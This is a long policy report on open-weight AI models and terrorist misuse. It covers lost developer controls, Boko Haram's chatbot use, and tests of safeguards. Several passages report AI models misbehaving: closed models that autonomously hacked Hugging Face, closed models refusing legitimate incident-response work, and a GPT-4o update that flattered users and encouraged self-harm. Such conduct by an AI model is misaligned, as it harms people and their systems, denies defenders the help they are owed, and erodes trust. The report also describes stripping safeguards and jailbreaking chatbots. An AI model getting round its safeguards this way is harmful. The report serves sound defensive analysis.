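# Coalitions to govern open-weight AI models, and how to target terrorist misuse without hampering other users

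## What publishing a model's weights changes

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights have been published by its developer, so anyone can download, change and run it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A large language model has billions of them, stored in files that people can copy and share. The developer of a closed model keeps those files private and lets people use the model only through a service, either a chatbot or an interface (API) that other software sends requests to. Claude, from the US company Anthropic, is closed, while Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells closed models but has also published the weights of its gpt-oss models.

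A government that wants to keep terrorists from using a closed model can go to the company that runs it. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company runs that copy, and the developer cannot control it. Limiting terrorist use therefore takes the help of many parties, and their measures may also affect the far larger number of people who use the model lawfully.

### How people use open weights

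People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that places few restrictions on users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, explains that most developers of these models publish the weights but not the training code or data. Meta's licence for Llama also restricts what users may do. Access to closed models varies too. Some developers offer only an app, while others let customers adapt a model that stays on the developer's computers. Control over a model depends mainly on whether the developer lets others download its files.

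Companies that publish a model's weights can still earn money from it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, still sells subscriptions and API access after a release (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

Once people have the files, they often fine-tune the model, which means training it on additional data. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to legal drafting, for example, or to a language that its developer neglected. It costs far less than building a leading model from scratch, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation is a different technique, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It requires only the teacher's outputs, so people can also distill closed models, sometimes against the developer's wishes.

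Running a model locally means running it on one's own machines, so the questions and answers do not reach the developer. The largest models need more computing power than a household has. Users without that much power can buy access from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers.

Open-weight models used to be well behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by only four months on average. In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to an October 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. If those gaps hold, many of the capabilities that closed developers guard today will be available within a year in models anyone can download.

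### The controls a developer gives up

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what a developer can do when it hosts its own model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. Anthropic used most of these powers in June 2026, when it had to withdraw a model three days after releasing it.

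On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, having learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling the model for every customer. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls 18 days after the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and access returned on July 1. Anthropic maintained throughout that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. Whether or not the technique was dangerous, Anthropic was able to disable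 the model, strengthen its safeguards and restore access.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use the model. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attacks, and it conceded that this policy had a downside with customers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such data to retain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that after release, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse back to its source. They add that closed developers have only a narrow view of what customers do downstream. Their document carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models, wrote it jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

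Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's power to refuse customers. A closed developer can check identities, enforce a usage policy and choose whom to serve. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. An open-weight developer can prohibit certain uses in its licence, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

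After publishing a model's weights, a developer can release a corrected version but has to persuade users to switch, because the old one keeps working. The people with most reason to prefer the faulty version are the least likely to switch. With a closed model, the developer can replace the faulty version itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not roll back in this way.

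Finally, the developer loses the ability to withdraw the model, which is probably the most important of the lost controls. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over three million times a month from Hugging Face, a repository that stores and distributes model files. Deleting a model from a repository deters casual misusers, who may not find another copy, but determined ones can look for a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but cannot undo a release. Developers could also lose this control over a closed model if thieves took its weights, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

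### Safeguards that users can remove

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. On a closed service they stay in place because the developer runs them, but anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards. This produces a stripped model, which answers requests that the original would have refused. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. One skilled person can strip a model and share it with people who couldn't have done so themselves. Safeguards can also weaken by accident, and Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect.

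Casper and colleagues argue that someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough effort, so protective techniques can at best make doing so onerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) called the techniques available for open-weight models "immature" in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

Users can also "jailbreak" closed models with unusual prompts that get past the safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent this completely. But the developer of a closed model can notice a jailbreak and block it, as with Fable 5, whereas no developer can restore safeguards that someone has stripped from a downloaded model. Most users have neither the skill nor a motive to remove safeguards. The largest models also take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from frontier open-weight models comes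 mainly from well-resourced actors. These barriers are lower for smaller models, and lower still when someone else runs the stripped model as a service.

### What lawful users gain

The simplest attraction of open-weight models is their price, since they cost nothing beyond the computing to run them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, acknowledged this in a July 2026 statement that called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Other expenses offset part of the saving. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, notes that users swap access fees for spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. A cheap model can cost more overall if it raises more false alarms.

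Publishing a model's weights makes privacy easier to get. A hospital can run the model over patient records without sending them to an outside company, and a software firm can do the same with code it may not share. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware, found that members valued privacy, stability and the predictable cost of buying equipment once. Some also objected to a developer deciding what counts as acceptable use, and saw freedom from that control as a benefit. This complicates efforts to stop terrorists, because these lawful users want to run models without being observed.

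Researchers need the weights for work that an API does not allow, such as tracing what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. With the weights, outsiders can also test a developer's claims, and security teams can attack a model with the same tools that real attackers would use. DeepSeek's publication of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Weights alone do not make a model transparent, because outsiders also need the training data and code to fully reproduce it or be certain what went into it.

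The Fable 5 episode is also the best recent argument for not depending on a supplier. Anthropic's customers lost the model on the day of the order and had no say. An organisation running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working. But it would still depend on the developer for new versions, which the developer may stop publishing or release under stricter terms. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, warns that an organisation relying on successive releases could then reach a "dead end".

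The order singled out foreign nationals wherever they were, which raised a further issue for users outside the United States. A ministry or bank that runs an open-weight model in its own country can keep its data there under domestic privacy and security rules, and a foreign government cannot shut the model off by ordering a foreign company to end access. Tse and colleagues count local governance of data among the main benefits of open weights, along with access for developing regions that might otherwise have little part in AI development.

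People disagree about whether open weights also make the public safer. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed, grants that developers cannot control weights once they are released. It argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outsiders examining a model will find and fix more flaws. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with this part, arguing that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while a defence would take years to build. Both positions could be right, since access could favour defenders in one field and attackers in another. Amodei proposes testing each sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, and basing the release decision on the results.

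The question seemed less pressing in 2024, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed open weights for the federal government. *Public Safety*, one part of NTIA's report, observed that nobody could feasibly reverse a release. But it judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, meaning help beyond what public sources on the internet offered. By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues recorded, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. All three companies could add these safeguards to services they ran themselves.

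### Two questions

No single party controls a model once its weights are published, so several must act to prevent misuse. The developer decides whether to publish and what to test beforehand, but has much less influence afterward. Many users get access to the model through repositories and inference providers. Sellers of dangerous materials become involved later, if an attacker tries to turn the model's advice into a weapon. Governments can require or persuade any of these parties to do more. Each party can influence only part of this process, and one that doesn't cooperate can supply what the others restrict.

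Coalitions that govern open-weight models need to act against a very small group of users without burdening the rest. There are few known cases of terrorists using AI of any kind, while gpt-oss-120b alone is downloaded millions of times a month. Even the repair to Fable 5 burdened lawful users, since Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine programming. The suspension affected them more. Although Anthropic ran the model, had an account for every customer and had an order that named the class of people to exclude, it could not reliably tell those people from the others in time, so it shut out everyone.

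## What terrorists have done with AI, and what open models add

Terrorists have used AI to help plan attacks. Where the tool is known, it has usually been a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT, which its developer runs and can monitor. There is no well-documented case yet of a terrorist planning an attack with an open-weight model on a private computer. The concern about open-weight models rests mainly on tests in which models with their safeguards removed answered almost every dangerous request. Researchers disagree about how much those answers would help an attacker.

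### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of a terrorist group's use of AI is *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. It is the first field study of how an active terrorist organisation adopted AI. It covers Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria with two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State-aligned ISWAP. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Former members seldom talk to researchers, and Juelich attributes the access to almost a decade of work on the group.

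Former members described using AI before, during and after operations. Beforehand, they asked chatbots to identify captured military equipment, help fix weapons and improve explosive devices. During operations they sought tactical advice, and afterward they reviewed what had gone wrong. One former fighter credited AI with changing how the group deployed its men. The group had sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and then learned that 20 were sometimes enough. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) also lists logistics and operational security (ways to avoid detection) as uses.

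Some of the questions were harmless in themselves. A former ISWAP commander told Juelich that the group had used AI to learn how to jump over trenches on motorcycles, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A stunt rider could have asked the same thing. Other questions, such as those about the design of explosives, were the kind that safeguards are supposed to block. Some former members also said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional.

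Both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Members of these units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other people, so neither faction would lose its skill with AI if one member died or defected. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders, and one session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers provided laptops, set up accounts and helped with problems later.

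The interviewees named six systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek and Meta have published open-weight models but also run chatbots online. Boko Haram's units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, which they would not have needed to run a model on their own laptops. The group therefore seems to have relied on hosted services, even from companies whose models it could have downloaded.

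The chatbots sometimes refused to help, but former members described this as manageable. Trained users tried jailbreaks and deceptive prompts, asked the foreign trainers for help, and moved to another account when a platform blocked them. Juelich did not test whether these methods would work on newer systems.

The interviews in Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, are good evidence that Boko Haram used AI and organised itself to do so, since people from two rival factions gave similar accounts. They are much weaker evidence that AI made the group deadlier. Juelich does not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, so people who described the earliest training sessions, in 2023, were recalling events from well over a year before. The chatbots also arrived together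 with foreign trainers. If those trainers also knew about bombs and tactics, they may have contributed more than the chatbots to any stronger explosives or better-planned raids.

### Plots elsewhere, and the missing open-weight cases

Boko Haram is an armed movement with camps and commanders, but many other known cases involve individuals or small cells. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that helps technology companies and governments counter terrorist use of the internet, tracks them. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

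That count includes violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, so it overstates the number of terrorist cases. A link to a death means only that the attacker had used AI, and the attack might well have happened anyway.

McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, one of the cases Tech Against Terrorism cites. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Webber found that plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Plotters used the tools to learn faster, do research, picture scenarios and get step-by-step guidance, according to Small Wars Journal.

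Sympathisers use hosted services too. DW reported that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who study online extremism, found supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups trading prompts and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. It also reported that some researchers believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones.

None of these accounts clearly describes an open-weight model running on a plotter's own computer. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker could contain such a case, because its published totals do not separate hosted tools from local ones. In a round of tests in October 2026, the group found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models it tested, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Such a chatbot may well run on an open-weight model, but its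 existence does not show that anybody used it to plan an attack.

A count of zero is only mildly reassuring, because local use is much harder to discover. Police can ask the company behind a hosted chatbot for records, but they would find a privately run model only if they seized the computer and thought to look for it. Court cases also lag months or years behind the conduct they concern, and they cover only people whom prosecutors charged.

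Stripped models have also become common only recently. One popular method, abliteration, alters a model's weights so that it no longer tends to refuse. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Foreign operatives were already training ISWAP commanders in 2023, before most of these models existed. Still, if terrorists had widely adopted local models by now, police would probably have found some on seized laptops.

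### What tests of chatbots show

With so few cases to study, researchers have tested the models directly. The best-known test of hosted chatbots comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly obtained attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814, November 2026) reports that two platforms produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform took less than 12 hours.

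GAO chose the most used platforms and assigned them to the two scenarios at random, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains. The results therefore give no reason to think the platforms that planned a bombing would have refused to plan an attack on the grid.

Every time, the platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. None of the information was new, but GAO was concerned by how quickly the chatbots combined it into a workable plan, which took hours instead of weeks or months.

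GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Such checks can show that a plan is feasible, but not whether a particular person would obtain the materials, build a working device and avoid arrest. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience, and its investigators may have been more skilled than most plotters.

If common techniques defeat the safeguards of the leading closed chatbots, terrorists have less need for an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But the closed platforms in the test did react. An account suspension delays an attacker and may draw attention, and an attacker running a model on their own computer risks neither.

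In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of what it describes as the first benchmark, or standardised test, built specifically for terrorist misuse. The group put almost 2,500 standalone questions to 27 leading models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. It then ran equivalent web searches, graded how much further each response went, and found that around a third of the responses gave usable uplift. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond publicly available information at least once, and nine of those gave accurate content that someone could act on.

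The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the information. A developer that checked only the opening words would count those responses as refusals.

The pilot's testers asked each question once, in English, and tried no jailbreaks or follow-up questions. They covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified, and the group therefore calls the results a conservative floor. Boko Haram's trained users, who kept trying after a refusal, would presumably have got more out of the same models. Compliance also varied widely around the average. Models complied more often when the user claimed a research purpose, and they refused some topics far more reliably than others.

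The pilot does not measure how many attacks AI will enable, because its graders scored text and did not observe what people could do with it. Tech Against Terrorism designed, funded and graded the test, and also offers to help developers with this kind of testing. The results would be more convincing if an independent team replicated them.

With their safeguards in place, open-weight models were not consistently worse than closed ones. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax from China close behind. Removing the safeguards made a much larger difference. Two models in the sample, which third parties had stripped of safeguards and posted on public repositories, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

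The first round of tests covered only two models, but a second round had similar results. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported results for more than 130 models, each tested with hundreds of requests. Some prompts began by stating plainly that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm. Three in five models failed, including every model whose safeguards had been removed by abliteration.

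According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. A model could refuse nearly everything and still fail. The overall failure rate depends on how many stripped models the group chose to include, and it cannot be compared with the pilot's "around a third", which is a share of responses, not models.

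TechCentral.ie's *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (2026) reports a more informative comparison, between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a copy with its safeguards removed. The original scored 97 out of 100 and the copy about three. The copy gave specific answers to questions about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the original had refused to answer. Because the two began as the same model, the loss of safeguards must explain most of the gap. Meta responded that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal or malicious use.

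A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on its capability as well as on whether it refuses requests. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good home computer, but it contains much less knowledge than the models behind the leading chatbots. Removing a model's safeguards can also make it perform worse in other ways. A terrorist may therefore have to choose between a capable chatbot that sometimes refuses and a weaker model that never does.

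Testing whether people can act on a chatbot's advice is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the best evidence for doubting that a chatbot's answers readily give people practical ability, because the researchers watched what people did instead of grading text.

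With 153 participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and current models are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025. The trial also tested laboratory biology, which demands more manual skill than many attacks do. Boko Haram's AI users were not really novices, because they served a group that already built bombs and fought battles. A bomb-maker with one specific problem may gain more from a chatbot than a beginner who has to learn everything.

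### Whether AI changes terrorism

Sceptical terrorism scholars accept that terrorists use AI, but expect it to make terrorists more efficient rather than transform what they do. They point out that terrorists have historically favoured technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. They think many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical and are based on worst-case reasoning.

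*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a similar position. It predicts that terrorist organisations will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms, and hardly at all on advanced systems of their own. It also predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Propaganda and recruitment are likely to be among the most important uses.

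Boko Haram fits much of this description, since it used commercial chatbots to do conventional things somewhat better. The emphasis on propaganda fits less well, because former members described using AI in bomb-making and battle planning, with staff dedicated to it. Small improvements can also add up to considerable change. Dynamite, air travel and smartphones were all developed for other people, and each changed what terrorists could do.

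The sceptics can add that knowledge has rarely been the only barrier to the most destructive weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes two others. First, a terrorist group with close ties to local people depends on them for recruits, resources and legitimacy. Indiscriminate killing could turn them against the group, so it may not want a catastrophic weapon at all. Second, a group that does want one still has to get the materials and organise the work. The paper concludes that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but that whether attacks succeed depends on how well the material and organisational barriers hold. Those barriers offer less protection against bombings and shootings, which require fewer people and more ordinary materials.

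Adam Hadley, the founder and executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists prefer technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and adaptable, then an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is close to ideal for them. Its use is also hard to detect, because no provider sees the conversation.

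That last point is the biggest difference between open-weight models and the hosted chatbots in the known cases. A company that runs a chatbot can report a dangerous user to the police. Bot Mutiny relays OpenAI's statement that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody can make such a referral about a conversation with an open-weight model on a private computer. Even so, Hadley's organisation does not want to ban open-weight models, and proposes to focus on how people evaluate and distribute them.

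Hadley also thinks the usual argument about uplift is wrong to focus on one decisive piece of information that turns a harmless person into a capable attacker. Hadley worries more about people who radicalise themselves, mostly online. Over a long conversation, a model might strengthen such a person's reasons for choosing a target, correct a misunderstanding or respond to the plan as a serious one, and these small effects could add up. This is plausible, but the pilot could not test it because it used single questions, and the Hong trial was about something else.

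The argument about terrorists' preferences shows that a stripped model would suit them, but not that they will adopt one. The argument is weakest on simplicity, because anyone can open ChatGPT on a phone, while running a model locally takes a suitable computer and some technical skill. The models that fit on an ordinary laptop are also much less capable than the best hosted ones. As long as trained users can persuade the leading chatbots to help, they have little reason to accept the extra trouble and worse advice. Boko Haram's choices are consistent with this.

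Those incentives could change. Juelich urges AI companies to test their safeguards against organised users who share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. If the companies stop these users, their groups will have more reason to try open models, which nobody can take away from them. Boko Haram's foreign contacts already supply laptops and technical help, so a lack of skill might not hold it back for long.

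The strongest open-weight models would give terrorists better advice than smaller ones, but they are too large to run on a laptop. Terrorists could get around this by using an inference provider that hosted a version with its safeguards removed. They would then again depend on a company that could check their identities, watch for signs of an attack and close their accounts.

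## The companies and communities between a published model and its users

A published model can pass through other businesses besides an inference provider. For example, Meta trained and published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the small model whose stripped copy scored about three out of 100 in Tech Against Terrorism's October tests. Repositories such as Hugging Face distribute the files, and people who download them make altered versions and upload those. Some users run a version at home. Others reach one through an inference provider, or through an application that may not show which model it runs on.

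Each of these companies and communities can see a little of what happens to the model, and most can deny someone a model or a service. A repository can delete a model whose safeguards have been removed, but it can't see what people ask the model after downloading it. An inference provider does see what its users ask, but people can run the model without using that provider.

### Two maps of who is involved

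Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* grew out of a workshop the non-profit held with the code-hosting site GitHub in April 2024. It sorts the companies in the chain into four kinds: model providers (the developers), model adapters (those who modify models), hosting services and application developers. It lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to misuse, along with the actors best placed to carry out each one.

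One of Partnership on AI's examples is sexual images of real people made without their consent. Developers can screen the training data, and those who adapt the models can add filters. Hosts can remove models tailored to making such images, application makers can let users report abuse, and social media companies can limit the spread of any images that get through. Sharing the work this way means nobody has to do everything, but Partnership on AI warns that with so many actors, some responsibilities can be neglected.

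*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) divides the field differently. Its "builders and enablers" include developers, funders, investors, open-source communities, and infrastructure and platform providers. "Evaluators and standard-setters" assess models and decide what counts as too risky. "Implementers and enforcers" are governments, security agencies and other public institutions.

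Partnership on AI lists developers and repositories as separate actors because they hold different powers, while Özcan and colleagues put them in one group. Partnership on AI treats governments as an outside influence and gives independent evaluators no column of their own, whereas Özcan and colleagues give each a third of their table. The Partnership on AI map is better for working out who could turn a terrorist away, and the other is better for working out who would set the rules. Neither includes the shop that sells a terrorist chemicals. The table below follows the Partnership on AI map and adds the people it leaves out.

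| Actor | What it can see | What it could refuse | What it has pledged | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests; later, download counts | To publish the weights | A safety framework, in some cases | Trust after an attack; users if it holds back |
| Repository | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts | To host a model | Its own content rules | Uploaders and traffic |
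| Modifier | The altered model | To strip safeguards or share the result | Usually just the licence | Very little, if anonymous |
| Inference provider | Accounts, payments and, if it looks, prompts | A customer, a model or a request | Its terms of service | Customers who want privacy |
| Cloud company | Who rents its machines, and how many | A customer | Its terms of service | Large business customers |
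| Application maker | Requests made through its product | Requests outside the product's purpose | Its terms of service | Users annoyed by wrong refusals |
| Local user | Everything | Nothing obliges them to refuse | The licence | Privacy, if others start watching |
| Chip maker | Its direct buyers | A sale | Security tools, in NVIDIA's case | Sales |
| Seller of dangerous materials | The buyer and the order | A sale | Nothing specific to AI | Lawful trade |
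| Counter-terrorism specialist | Plots, propaganda, former members | Nothing | To test models, in one case | Funding and sources |
| Security defender | Attacks on its own systems or clients | Very little | To share tools | Models that will handle attack data |

### From the developer to the user

A developer has most of its control over an open-weight model before publishing it, when it can still filter the training data, test the model, bring in outside testers or hold the weights back. Partnership on AI relays a suggestion that developers should hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because they can do much less about open models after release.

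Developers' safety practices vary a great deal. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also found that Mistral, the French developer, had published a framework for moderating user inputs but none for testing what its models could do. Meta had a safety framework but released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against it. Either company may have improved since, but no common standard obliged them to.

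After release, the developer has its licence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

Developers do have a selfish reason to care about misuse. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion piece from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns that a major AI-enabled attack could bring heavy-handed regulation, including restrictions on distributing models. But such rules would affect every developer, so a company that pays for careful testing would still suffer if a rival's model were used in an attack.

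Repositories hold the files and know who uploaded them. They can read the description, where the uploader of a stripped model often states that its safeguards have been removed, and they can scan or test the model itself. They can't see what happens after the download. They also host too much for any staff to examine by hand. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Deleting too eagerly will drive lawful uploaders elsewhere, but a repository that deletes nothing becomes the easiest place to find a stripped model.

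Some repositories also let visitors run a model on the site. Partnership on AI points out that this gives the repositories powers like an application maker's, such as monitoring use. The same company can therefore know a good deal about someone who runs a model on its site but almost nothing about someone who downloads it.

Modifiers are the hardest group to describe because they include nearly everybody who does something useful with open weights. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes is a modifier, and so is an anonymous hobbyist who removes a model's refusals for fun. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a single graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to roughly 1%. Larger models are more difficult, but others have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with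 a trillion parameters.

Several of Partnership on AI's 15 measures ask developers to give modifiers better documentation, safety tools and advice. These help a hospital that might weaken its model's safeguards by accident, but they don't stop someone who removes safeguards deliberately. Partnership on AI also distinguishes reckless use from intentional misuse, and suggests that addressing intentional misuse may require spending on public safety outside the AI industry. It expects that modifiers may need closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matures.

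Inference providers are in a much better position because they have an account and a payment for each customer, and the prompts pass through their machines, although some promise not to keep them. Hadley singles them out as well placed to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. A cloud company that only rents out computers knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but the customer chooses the model, and the company would normally have no legitimate reason to read the prompts.

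These companies matter most for models too large to run at home, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Hadley is right that size is a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, since it falls once anyone with enough machines serves the public a version stripped of its safeguards. But so few suppliers have enough machines that they can be listed by name. Small models have no such bottleneck because people can run them at home.

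Application makers see the requests that users make through their products and can refuse those that don't fit the product's purpose. The maker of a legal drafting tool can block every question about explosives and lose hardly any customers. The maker of a general chatbot has no such narrow purpose to enforce. Both can suspend accounts, but terrorists who are blocked can use the underlying model directly.

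Partnership on AI cautions that the chain is not really linear, and this may be what matters most about it for preventing terrorist misuse. The longest route runs through five or six companies. The shortest goes from the developer to a repository to the user's laptop, and neither the developer nor the repository ever sees a prompt. Measures that work well at the inference provider or the application therefore affect only people who choose a longer route.

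### People outside the chain

Chip makers sell the hardware that every model runs on, but they sell mostly to distributors, computer makers and data centres, and they have little view of a chip after the sale. Even large consignments can be diverted. The White House accused Moonshot of using restricted NVIDIA chips that it had acquired through Thailand, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026), though officials published no technical evidence for their wider allegations about Kimi K3. If a chip maker can lose track of equipment on that scale, it has no prospect of noticing the sale of one graphics card in a shop. Refusing sales may slow a company or country that is training a large model, but it is far too imprecise for finding a terrorist who wants to run a small one.

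NVIDIA also profits when more people run models on their own equipment, and few companies would lose more from restrictions on open weights. Its arguments for open weights may still be right.

Sellers of dangerous materials can refuse a buyer without knowing whether the recipe came from a model stripped of its safeguards, ChatGPT or a library book. Breaking Defense contrasts the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the much cruder Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 to argue that better information makes attacks deadlier. But the deadlier attack also required extensive purchases, because its makers had to source and assemble the ingredients for a device weighing thousands of pounds. Sellers can't help against an armed group like Boko Haram, which captures weapons instead of buying them. Restricting sales also burdens farmers, laboratories and builders who need the same goods.

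Counter-terrorism specialists control no part of the chain, but they have knowledge that the companies mostly lack about what plotters ask for and which groups are recruiting. They can't share all of it, because some comes from people who would be in danger if their names got out.

The lawful work of security defenders, who protect computer networks, closely resembles an attack. In July 2026 two closed OpenAI models, acting on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, the main repository for open-weight models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion, closed models refused to help, apparently mistaking them for the attackers. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own servers. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* (2026) says that the model analysed more than 17,000 actions and helped to contain the breach. The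 industry was organising to defend open weights that same month.

### The July 2026 letter and alliance

On July 24, 2026, Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Press counts of the signatories differ because companies kept joining. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported 76, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on August 2. On the letter's page, Microsoft reports more than 270 companies and organisations as of August 3, and it has since stopped adding names.

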